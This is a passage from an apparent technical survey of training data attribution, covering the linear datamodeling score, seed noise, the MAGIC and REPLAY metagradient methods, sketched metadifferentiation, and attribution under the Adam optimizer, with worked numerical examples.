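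Shapley values from retraining are the hardest to obtain. Calculating them exactly for 20 samples would take over a million training runs. Monte Carlo estimation averages over random orderings of the samples instead of all orderings, but 1,000 orderings of 1,000 samples would still take up to a million runs. These values would also be an unfair test of In-Run Data Shapley, which uses a different utility.

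### The linear datamodeling score

Most studies compare scores with subset retraining, using the LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom compute it as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, each leaving out the same fraction of the samples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query's loss.
3. Predict each of these losses from the attribution scores.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and observed losses.
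5. Do this for many queries and average the results.

For the third step, write $\tau(z, q)$ for the attribution score. Leaving a sample out should raise the loss by its score, so the prediction for a subset $S$ is

$$\hat f_q(S) = \ell(\theta, q) + \sum_{z \notin S} \tau(z, q)$$

Suppose there are four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
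| A | 2.31 | 2.33 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2.32 | 2.30 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2.35 | 2.41 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2.39 | 2.36 | 4 | 3 |

With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of subset $i$, and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

The method put A and B in the wrong order, and C and D too, but it correctly predicted that leaving out the samples missing from C or D would do more harm.

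The LDS uses only ranks, so predictions that are ten times too large get the same LDS as accurate ones. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of two popular methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them alongside the observed losses. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that scores can be used as amounts of money or as forecasts of the loss itself.

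The LDS also assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its samples' individual effects. The example with two identical samples breaks this assumption, so a method can be right about each sample on its own and still score lower on groups.

A method can also get a respectable LDS when its scores for individual samples are inaccurate, because the LDS is based on sums of scores over large groups. If each of 100 subsets leaves out 1% of the data, the average sample is missing from only one subset, which is far too few to check its score individually. A method that gave all pictures of trucks the same score might get a respectable LDS if the number of trucks in a subset affected the loss.

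A method can get a positive LDS without using any information from the training run. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed scores from untrained networks with random parameters. TracIn and influence functions still had LDS values above zero, and TRAK did better than either. The values are presumably positive because even an untrained network produces similar gradients for similar samples. A low positive LDS is therefore poor evidence that an in-run method has captured anything specific to the run.

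A method can still be useful when its ranking is poor. Someone looking for the ten documents that most influenced an answer, for example, doesn't need the rest of the ranking to be right. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove that TRAK's approximations can produce errors as large as the influences themselves, so its exact ranking may be badly wrong. It still separates samples with very large influence from those with little. Their main results apply to models with fewer parameters than training samples, which excludes many neural networks.

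### How the design of the test changes the result

An LDS is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the data was left out. Most scores are linear approximations around the original training set, so they become less accurate as more data is left out. Ilyas and Engstrom's method had a nearly perfect LDS with 1% of the samples left out and a lower one with 20%. When the retrainings use different seeds, the effect of leaving out a very small fraction is also hard to distinguish from the noise. Bae and colleagues left out half of the data in most of their comparisons. The methods ranked in much the same order at other fractions, except when single samples were removed.

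The size of the training set also matters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that all of them did better when there were fewer training samples to score. A high LDS on a few thousand samples may therefore overstate how well a method would do on a larger dataset.

The LDS is more precise with more subsets. If the predictions are unrelated to the results, the Spearman correlation for one query still varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$. This is 0.30 for 12 subsets, 0.10 for 100 and 0.05 for 400. With only four subsets, as in the example above, random predictions would score 0.6 or more about 21% of the time.

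*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports scoring the data from an entire training run of an 86-million-parameter language model. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed (p = 0.50) and 0.168 with another (p = 0.60), each measured on 12 subsets. Tests this small were enough to rule out the near-perfect agreement that the same method reached over short stretches of training, but they can't distinguish a weak relationship from none.

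### Noise between seeds

Ilyas and Engstrom split the squared error and treat the variation between seeds as the irreducible part, because no method can predict it from the data. If removing a group of samples raises the loss by 0.01 on average and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically be off by 0.03 for a single run.

This also limits the correlation that any method can reach. Suppose the expected loss varies between subsets with a standard deviation of $s$, each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the researcher averages over $R$ seeds per subset. A method that predicts every expected loss exactly will then have a Pearson correlation with the observed losses of about

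$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2 / R}}$$

The limit for Spearman correlation is similar. If the subsets matter as much as the noise, so that $s = \sigma$, a perfect method reaches 0.71 with one seed and 0.95 with ten. If they matter only a tenth as much, which is plausible when the subsets differ by a few samples, it reaches 0.10 with one seed and needs 1,000 seeds to reach 0.95.

The poor results for single samples may therefore reflect noise rather than bad methods. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy" and shows that common methods can predict the effects of removing a sample well, given enough runs to measure them.

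Measuring them takes many training runs. *LoRIF* measured them for 50 training sequences from a set of only 1,024. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, or 2,550 runs in total. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds each, or 500 to 10,000 runs per task.

The noise also seems to increase with model complexity. With varying batches, Nguyen and colleagues' average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for their two-layer convolutional network to 0.37 for a three-layer one. For a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network, it was 0.79. Part of this noise comes from their analysis, which compares every model trained with the sample to every model trained without it, even when their seeds differ. *LoRIF* instead pairs models with the same seed, which should make small effects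 easier to detect.

Stable scores can also be inaccurate. On the digits, when the starting parameters varied, the p-value was 0.33 for the true effects but 0.003 for scores based on the cosine between gradients. Nguyen and colleagues call such scores overconfident because they hardly change between seeds, even though the effects they are meant to estimate change much more. They recommend testing methods only on pairs of training and test samples with a stable true effect. This makes the test more reliable, but finding such pairs requires the same repeated retraining.

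Even with unlimited runs, the ordinary LDS would measure only how well a method predicts the mean. In a small regression task, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that removing one point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another made the predictions much more uncertain. The paper proposes versions of the LDS that compare whole distributions.

### Fixing the seed

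Keeping the random choices the same in every retraining removes the irreducible error, so a perfect method could reach an LDS of 1 with a single run per subset.

Deleting a sample and then shuffling the rest with the same seed can put them in a completely different order. Ilyas and Engstrom instead keep the sample in its batch and set its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves all the other samples where they were.

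The drawback is that the result applies to only one run. Lee and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens over short stretches of training, and within the same run the scores predicted the results of retraining well. But when they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new rankings of the same blocks had Spearman correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 with the original rankings. Broader patterns were more stable. For instance, worked arithmetic examples were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

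A buyer who wants to know which individual documents will help the next model would learn little from such a ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect method for single models could also be used to answer questions about the training procedure, by averaging its predictions over many seeds. But this requires training and scoring a model for every seed, so accounting for the noise again takes many training runs.

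### Runs that refuse to repeat

Two runs with the same seed, data and code can still end with slightly different parameters. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Later training steps can then enlarge the difference.

Deng and colleagues found this error to be small compared with the errors of the attribution methods. When they separated the sources of error for a small network trained on MNIST, they grouped floating-point and GPU effects with the higher-order terms that the formulas ignore, and even the combined remainder was consistently small. A large model trained on many GPUs could behave differently, especially since removing one sample from a huge dataset has a tiny effect. A simple check is to repeat the run without removing anything. If the query's loss changes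 by as much as it does when a sample is missing, the test can't measure that sample's effect.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library with a deterministic trainer that avoids the problem. The library also automates the retraining needed for an LDS. In one test, they followed an experiment by Ilyas and Engstrom, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times. They chose the batch size themselves because the original paper didn't give it. Averaged over 50 queries, the LDS was 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's exact method. SOURCE scored lower than MAGIC partly because it is defined as an average over data orders, while this test measures the effect under one particular order.

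### Settings of the attribution methods

Attribution methods have hyperparameters, settings that the user must choose, such as the checkpoints for TracIn, the size of a random projection, and the damping in an influence function. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these choices matter for TracIn, TRAK, LoGra and several kinds of influence function. It used a simple network on MNIST, a larger one on photographs, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and calculated the LDS from 50 retrained models.

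Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For one kind of influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings also differed between tasks. Gradients from the fifth epoch gave the best results on MNIST but poor ones on the photographs. Surprisingly, using a model from later in training sometimes lowered the LDS, and Weiyi Wang and colleagues do not establish why.

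Settings can also interact. Earlier work had found that TRAK got worse with larger projections, even though a larger projection preserves more information. The new tests showed that larger projections need more damping, and that they give better results when they have enough of it.

These findings cast some doubt on published rankings of methods. A gap between two methods might disappear if both were tuned equally well, and most benchmarks use the settings from the original papers. Tuning every method on the same LDS test would be fairer, but it requires the retraining that attribution is supposed to make unnecessary. For damping, Weiyi Wang and colleagues derive a way to choose the value without retraining, which worked well in their experiments. They offer no such method for choosing TracIn's checkpoints.

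### Indirect tests and shared benchmarks

Indirect tests need less computation and are closer to what users want, but different tests can favour different methods. Bae and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test samples and counted how many the model got wrong after they removed the top-ranked training samples and retrained. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did better than the other methods in this test, but not in the LDS with averaged scores. They caution that it is often unclear how tasks such as finding mislabelled data relate to predicting the effect of removing samples.

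Deletion tests need a comparison with random removal, because removing any data can raise the loss. Quirke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on biology text, then removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores for a set of biosecurity questions. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is strong evidence that the highest-scoring tokens included useful ones, but it doesn't test the order of tokens within the top 10% or within the rest.

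Shared benchmarks make such comparisons easier to repeat. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a library of several attribution methods, three tests and the trained models needed to run them, which saves other researchers hundreds of retrainings. Every method tested predicted leave-one-out effects better than chance with logistic regression, but none did with neural networks. TracInCP still did better than chance on neural networks in the LDS and the search for mislabelled samples.

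Scores based on the cosine between gradients also beat chance on the LDS, but not in the search for wrong labels, probably because that search ranks samples by self-influence. The cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every sample gets the same score.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models that avoids large-scale retraining. It covers choosing training data, finding toxic or biased samples, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on every task, and simple alternatives that don't use attribution sometimes did as well or better. Finding toxic samples became much harder when the data also contained safe refusals to toxic requests. The benchmark includes gradient dot products, but not the full TracIn method.

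Yu, Wang and colleagues do include TracIn and SOURCE in their benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that only known documents could have taught it the answers. They trained three models for each version of the data and measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. TracIn and SOURCE never found more than about a third of them, while BM25, a standard search method that matches words, did well throughout.

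This is a clean test of tracing, but a document that states a fact may not have had much influence. In some versions, 50 documents state the same fact, so an accurate leave-one-out score could be close to zero for a document that the benchmark counts as a correct answer.

None of these benchmarks includes In-Run Data Shapley or data value embedding. Most evidence comparing these two methods with others comes from the papers that introduced them and from studies with their own test designs.

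## Can the effect of every sample be computed exactly?

SOURCE and data value embedding both approximate how later steps alter a sample's effect. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom released in April 2025, avoids those approximations by differentiating the whole training run.

### Training as a function of the weights

The method gives every training sample $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. An SGD step then becomes

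$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_i)$$

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary run, and setting a weight to 0 removes that sample. If the starting parameters, the data order and all other random choices stay fixed, the weights alone determine the final model. The whole run is then a function $f_q(w)$ that takes the weights and returns the query's loss.

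The derivative of this function is a metagradient, the general name for the derivative of a final model's output with respect to a choice made before training. It has one entry per sample, which gives the rate at which the query's loss changes as that sample's weight rises. A helpful sample has a negative entry, so the attribution score is the entry with its sign reversed:

$$\tau(z_i, q) = -\frac{\partial f_q}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w = (1, \ldots, 1)}$$

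The metagradient, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the exact influence function, is not a new quantity. It agrees with Koh and Liang's formula when the loss is strictly convex and the run has converged. For plain SGD, a sample's score equals Hara and colleagues' SGD-influence summed over all the steps that used the sample.

### Stepping backward with REPLAY

Software usually computes derivatives by recording every elementary operation and working backward through the record. Training is also a sequence of such operations, but recording all of them would take terabytes even for a small MNIST run, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, differentiates one training step at a time instead.

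Let $s_t$ be the optimizer's state before step $t$. For SGD this is just the parameters, and for Adam it also includes the running averages of past gradients. Each step computes the next state as $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$. REPLAY then works as follows:

1. Set a vector $\Delta_T$ to the gradient of the query's loss at the final state.
2. Load the state $s_t$ and the batch for the last step, $t = T - 1$.
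3. For each sample in the batch, compute $\Delta_{t+1}^\top\, \partial h_t / \partial w_i$, which is the effect of its weight on the query's loss through this step, and add it to the sample's total.
4. Compute $\Delta_t = (\partial h_t / \partial s_t)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$, which is the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the earlier state.
5. Move back one step and repeat from the second instruction until the start of the run.

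For SGD, the fourth instruction multiplies the vector by $I - \eta_t H_t$, as in Hara and colleagues' backward sweep. For Adam, the software differentiates the Adam update itself, so there is no optimizer mismatch.

Differentiation can also run forward, carrying a small change in the weights from the first training step to the last. Each pass gives the effect of one change on every query, so scoring all the samples separately would take one pass per sample.

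Like Hara and colleagues' algorithm, the backward sweep needs the states in reverse order. Storing them all takes even more space with Adam, whose state holds three numbers per parameter. For a billion-parameter model in 32-bit numbers, each state takes 12 GB, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 120 TB.

REPLAY saves only some of the states and recomputes the rest, which works because the run is deterministic. For a run of 10,000 steps, it could repeat the run once and save every hundredth state. It would then repeat the last 100 steps, keep all their states, go backward through them, delete them, and do the same for the previous 100 steps. It would never store more than about 200 states at once, or 2.4 TB.

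REPLAY can split longer runs at more levels. With $T$ steps and $k$ parts at each level, it stores up to $k \log_k T$ states and trains $1 + \log_k T$ times, including the original run. In the example, $k$ is 100, so REPLAY stores up to 200 states and trains three times. Setting $k$ to 2 would reduce this to about 27 states but require about 14 runs.

### An exact derivative and a straight line

The derivative is exact apart from rounding errors, but it describes a tiny change in a sample's weight, whereas removing the sample changes the weight from 1 to 0. MAGIC predicts the effect of removal by assuming that the loss keeps changing at the same rate, so the predicted rise in loss is the sum of the removed samples' scores.

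The earlier one-parameter run that used the same sample in two epochs shows how far off this can be. If the sample has weight $w$, the parameter ends at $2w - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and the query's loss is

$$f_q(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2w - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - 2\big)^2$$

At $w = 1$ the loss is 0.125 and its derivative is exactly −0.5, so the sample's score is 0.5. If the weight falls to 0.99, the predicted rise in loss is 0.005 and the true rise is 0.0051. If the weight falls to 0, the predicted rise is 0.5 and the true rise is 1.875.

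### Making training smooth

The straight-line prediction works only if the derivative changes slowly as the weights change. Ilyas and Engstrom call this condition smoothness, meaning that doubling a small change in a weight should roughly double its effect on the loss. Ordinary training is often not smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training code, many metagradients were infinite.

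They therefore devised a measure of smoothness that takes three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second shifts the data slightly in a random direction, and the third shifts it twice as far. For each parameter, they check whether the second half of the shift moved it in the same direction as the first half. The measure averages this agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that moved further, and ranges from −1 to 1. Developers can use it to compare training recipes before computing any metagradients.

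Engstrom and colleagues tested recipes for ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Training became smoother when they widened the layers, scaled down the network's outputs, or placed batch normalization before the activation functions instead of after. In later experiments they replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, with average pooling. The largest value can switch abruptly from one input to another, while an average changes gradually.

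Adam needs a different change. It divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which becomes infinite as $v$ approaches zero. Adding a small constant inside the square root limits the derivative. With the constant of $10^{-6}$ that Ilyas and Engstrom used for one model, it can't exceed 500.

These changes seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. In an experiment on data poisoning, Engstrom and colleagues' smooth recipe reached 92.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for the corresponding standard recipe. They then used metagradients from the smooth recipe to alter 2.5% of the training images, aiming to reduce accuracy as much as possible. Training on the altered images lowered accuracy to 78% with the smooth recipe and 82.6% with the standard one. Metagradients from a smooth recipe therefore transfer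 to standard training to some extent, at least for an attack on overall accuracy. But someone who used them to explain an existing model trained with a standard recipe would get scores for a somewhat different model.

Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The rest of the run is then smooth enough, but the samples used in those early steps get no scores. That could be a serious omission if the first samples have exceptionally high influence, as Wang and colleagues' embeddings suggested.

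Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it starts from a trained model. Pretraining is harder, and Lee and colleagues ran into numerical overflow when they differentiated a full pretraining run. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which uses metagradients to choose data weights, divides training into segments instead of differentiating through all of it. A derivative that stops at the end of a segment leaves out how later segments change a sample's effect.

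### How well MAGIC predicts removal

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three training runs:

| Model | Training data | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch for 12 epochs | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 test photographs |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned for four epochs | 4,608 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens | 50 test passages |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 300,000 instructions with answers | 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |

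Every retraining used the same random choices. With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while the better of TRAK and EK-FAC reached 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, unlike those of TRAK and EK-FAC.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which is meant to predict average results over many seeds and can't capture the details of one run. But the gap is far too large for this to justify preferring TRAK for questions about a particular model.

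The LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), including Ilyas, report that in their own runs exact metagradients on CIFAR-10 had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. But the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases for a small language model that they fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The fine-tuning took only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so the model probably changed too little for curvature to matter.

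Random removal is also an easy case for a linear prediction. Gunn (2026) objects in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that many important uses involve removing closely related samples together, such as all the work of one artist. As with the two identical samples earlier, removing all of them may do much more harm than the sum of their scores predicts. Removing a random 1% of the data hardly tests this, since both members of any given pair are removed together only about once in 10,000 draws. A nearly perfect LDS therefore doesn't mean that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing an entire source.

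### The cost of each query

According to Ilyas and Engstrom, computing a metagradient takes $T + T \log T$ training steps and memory that grows as $\log T$. In practice, it took three to five times as much compute as training the model, and every query needs its own metagradient.

Part of the computation goes to repeating steps to recover their states. The rest goes to differentiating each step, which already contains a backward pass. According to Engstrom and colleagues, a backward pass over a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Their code also needed 32-bit arithmetic and couldn't use the specialised software that makes normal training fast.

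For a single query, MAGIC is still fast compared with other methods. One CIFAR-10 query took about 15 minutes on an A100, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. However, the running time of those two methods hardly changes as queries are added, so MAGIC would lose its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

A query can also be the average loss over a whole validation set, which takes only one metagradient. This is enough to find data that helps or harms the model overall, but not to explain the model's answers to hundreds of separate questions.

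MAGIC's compute grows with the number of queries, while leave-one-out retraining takes one run per sample and then covers any number of queries. For 50,000 training photographs, retraining would take less compute only with more than 10,000 queries. Unlike the ghost dot-product, MAGIC can handle queries that arrive after training, but the developer must be able to reproduce the run exactly and have the compute for several more runs each time. For the largest language models, even one query would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

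### Many queries from a few sweeps

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed per query with a method called sketched metadifferentiation. They arrange the metagradients in a table $Y$ with one row per query and one column per training sample. Computing the table exactly takes one run of REPLAY per row, but they estimate it from fewer runs.

The method relies on differentiation being linear. REPLAY normally starts from one query's gradient and returns that query's row. If it starts from a mix of several queries' gradients, it returns the same mix of their rows, so a researcher can measure $B$ different mixes with $B$ sweeps.

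The next task is to estimate each query's row from the mixes. Chen and colleagues use the combination of the measured mixes that comes closest to the row, known as its projection. For one mix $u$, the estimate is

$$\hat Y_q = \frac{Y_q \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

This requires the dot product of $u$ with the unknown row $Y_q$. To compute it, Chen and colleagues treat $u$ as a small change in the sample weights and carry that change forward through training, a step they take from Gunn's work. This gives the corresponding change in the final parameters, whose dot product with a query's gradient is $u \cdot Y_q$. A single forward pass covers all the queries.

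Suppose two training samples have entries $(3, 1)$ for one query and $(1, 3)$ for another. A sweep that starts from the sum of the two queries' gradients returns the sum of these rows, $(4, 4)$. Each row has a dot product of 16 with $(4, 4)$, and $(4, 4)$ has a dot product of 32 with itself, so the estimate for both queries is $0.5 \times (4, 4) = (2, 2)$. This estimate preserves each query's total of 4 but loses the difference between the samples. A second sweep with a different mix of the gradients would recover both rows exactly, but that would take as many sweeps as running one for each query.

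### Choosing what to mix

The best mixes depend on which errors matter. Chen and colleagues developed two algorithms, MAGE to minimise the total squared error over the table and SPELL to maximise the average LDS. These aims conflict because some queries have much larger entries than others. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the row norms differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the quarter of rows with the largest norms accounted for 99.2% of the sum of the table's squared entries.

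MAGE chooses the mixes that capture as much of the queries' gradients as possible, so queries with long gradients dominate the choice. SPELL first divides each query by an estimate of its row's length, so all the queries count about equally. It updates these estimates after every sweep.

When Chen and colleagues ran 500 sweeps for the 1,000 queries, MAGE's overall error was 0.45% of the size of the table. But for the quarter of queries with the smallest entries, its LDS was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for SPELL and 0.88 for exact metagradients. A user can check for this imbalance in advance, because ordering the queries by gradient length gave almost the same ranking as ordering their rows by size.

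The main results are for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. Random mixes and sweeps that each start from a single query serve as comparisons, and both use the same projection:

| Training run | Sweeps | SPELL | Random mixes | Single queries | Exact, 500 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| TinyStories | 50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
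| TinyStories | 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.995 |

SPELL uses its sweeps better than the alternatives, but cutting the number of sweeps to 50, a tenth of what the exact table needs, loses more than 60% of the LDS. Each sweep takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 sweeps still take as much as 150 to 250 training runs, plus 50 forward passes. The exact table would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

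There may not be much room for improvement, because the queries seem to have too little in common for a few sweeps to cover them all well. By Chen and colleagues' approximation, the LDS is proportional to the share of a row's length that the mixes capture. If the 500 queries had nothing in common, 50 mixes could capture at most a tenth of the squared length on average, or about 0.32 of the length. With an exact LDS of 0.91, that gives an LDS of 0.29, not far below SPELL's 0.34. Even the best mixes by this approximation reached just 0.39, and finding them requires the full table.

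The results also don't show whether SPELL is better than methods that need less compute, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with TRAK or EK-FAC. The better of those two had an LDS of 0.25 in Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 test, so SPELL's advantage at 50 sweeps may be small, although that test used a different training recipe.

### Predictions that follow the curve

Sketched metadifferentiation saves computation, but its predictions are still linear. Gunn proposes a method that also includes higher derivatives and doesn't need the queries in advance.

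The method picks a random direction, with one complex number per training sample, and shifts the sample weights along it by an unknown amount $z$. It then trains the model using polynomials in $z$ instead of ordinary numbers, dropping all powers above a chosen limit. The final parameters are polynomials whose coefficients give their first, second and higher derivatives along that direction. The developer stores these polynomials for many random directions. When a query arrives, the developer applies its loss to the stored polynomials to get the derivatives of that loss, then takes a weighted average over the directions to estimate the effect of removing any chosen set of samples.

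Gunn tested this on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, by predicting the loss on the name "max" after removing all 18 names that contain an "x". With 500 random directions, predictions that included higher derivatives were more accurate than the linear prediction. The test covered only one query and one set of removed names, but that set is the kind of related group that random subsets miss.

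Gunn also proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition that held in the microgpt experiments. But with the constants in the proof, an error parameter of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure require about 60,000 random directions. Each direction takes more compute than an ordinary training run and as much storage as several models.

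## What changes when the model is trained with Adam?

MAGIC differentiates whatever update the optimizer makes, so it can handle both Adam and SGD, but each query takes as much compute as several training runs. The scores that need less compute rely on formulas for plain SGD. Developers train nearly all language models with Adam or AdamW, so researchers usually apply these formulas to runs that used a different optimizer. Deng and colleagues call the resulting error optimizer mismatch.

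### The update rules

Let $G_t$ be the gradient of the batch at step $t$, summed over its samples. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = (1 - \beta_1)\, G_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1 - \beta_2)\, G_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

These are the first and second moments. A typical value for $\beta_1$ is 0.9, while $\beta_2$ is often between 0.95 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early in training, so Adam divides $m_t$ by $1 - \beta_1^{t+1}$ and $v_t$ by $1 - \beta_2^{t+1}$ to correct them. With hats marking the corrected averages, the AdamW update is

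$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \left( \lambda \theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + c} \right)$$

The operations apply to each parameter separately, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The term $\lambda\theta_t$ is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step regardless of the data. With $\lambda = 0$, the update is plain Adam.

### Why the SGD formulas break

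The first problem is that a sample's gradient stays in Adam's running average after the step where it was computed. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the gradient has a weight of 0.1 at its own step, 0.09 at the next and 0.081 at the one after that. If the second moment stays roughly constant, only a tenth of the sample's direct effect on the parameters occurs at its own step, and it takes seven steps to reach half. For a sample in the last batch, the run ends before the other 90% can occur.

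Adam makes it harder to divide up the loss change at a single step. Most of the parameter update comes from earlier batches, so a formula that divides the whole loss change among the current samples credits them with the effects of earlier samples.

The second problem is the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, which makes the update nonlinear in the gradient. The effect is clearest at the first step, where $\hat m_0 = G_0$ and $\hat v_0 = G_0^2$, so every parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however large its gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has two samples, A with gradient 3 and B with gradient −1. SGD would move the parameter by $-2\eta$, which splits into $-3\eta$ from A and $+\eta$ from B. Adam moves it by $-\eta$. A alone would also have moved it by $-\eta$ and B alone by $+\eta$, so the separate effects add up to zero instead of $-\eta$.

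Later in training, the second moment averages over many batches, and with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the newest one has a weight of only 0.1%. The update is then nearly linear in the current gradient, but Adam still scales each parameter differently. Suppose the query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, one sample's gradient is $(4, 0)$ and another's is $(0, 1)$. The SGD formula ranks the first sample higher, because the dot products are 4 and 1. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 8 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, the scaled dot products are 0.5 and 2, so the ranking reverses.

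### SGD as a stand-in

The In-Run Data Shapley paper says that its fast computation doesn't extend directly to Adam because of Adam's normalization, but that SGD worked well as a stand-in in its experiments. The data value embedding paper says much the same.

These experiments give only weak support for using SGD-based scores when the model is trained with Adam. The In-Run Data Shapley experiments show that the scores can be useful for tasks such as filtering text, but they can be useful for this without matching the effects of samples under Adam. The comparison of data value embedding with actual removal used small networks trained with plain SGD, so it couldn't reveal any optimizer mismatch.

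The stand-in may still retain some information, because near-copies of a text have similar gradients that remain similar after Adam rescales them.

### A step-wise score for Adam

Ding and colleagues adapted In-Run Data Shapley to Adam. They define a subset's utility as how much the query's loss would change if the Adam step used only that subset. They assume that the optimizer's running averages start from their values at that point in the real run, and call this the fixed-state assumption. The original method likewise starts each step from the real run's parameters.

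The theorem in the paper gives the following score, with the sign changed to match the convention here:

$$\eta_t\, g_q^\top \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + c}$$

This can't be a sample's share because it contains only quantities for the whole batch. Every sample would get the same score, equal to the predicted fall in loss for the entire step. The formula that distinguishes between samples appears only in the appendix:

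$$\phi_z \approx \frac{\eta_t}{1 - \beta_1^{t+1}}\; g_q^\top\, \frac{\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_1)\, g_z}{A_t}, \qquad A_t = \sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}} + c$$

To derive their formula, Ding and colleagues write out the Adam step for sample $z$ alone and approximate the division with a first-order Taylor expansion around the previous second moment. They then drop the terms that contain the sample's own effect on the second moment, because these involve higher powers of its gradient, so the final formula uses the denominator from the previous second moment. They call this the linearized ghost approximation.

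The term with $m_{t-1}$ comes from earlier batches and is the same for every sample in the current batch. It doesn't change how samples rank within the batch, but each sample's score includes all of it. In a batch of 16, the term is therefore counted 16 times, and the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss at that step. A true Shapley value with the same fixed denominator would give each sample at most a sixteenth of it. The term also affects comparisons between steps, since a sample scores higher if it arrives when momentum from earlier batches happens to lower the query's loss.

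Ding and colleagues write that the standard ghost dot-product can then compute the scores. This needs an extra step, because a gradient divided entry by entry is generally no longer an outer product. One solution is to divide the query's gradient instead, once per training step. If $Q$ is the divided query gradient for one layer, the dot product for a sample with input $a$ and output gradient $b$ is $a^\top Q\, b$, which the program can compute without forming the sample's gradient. This takes more multiplications than the standard method's two short dot products.

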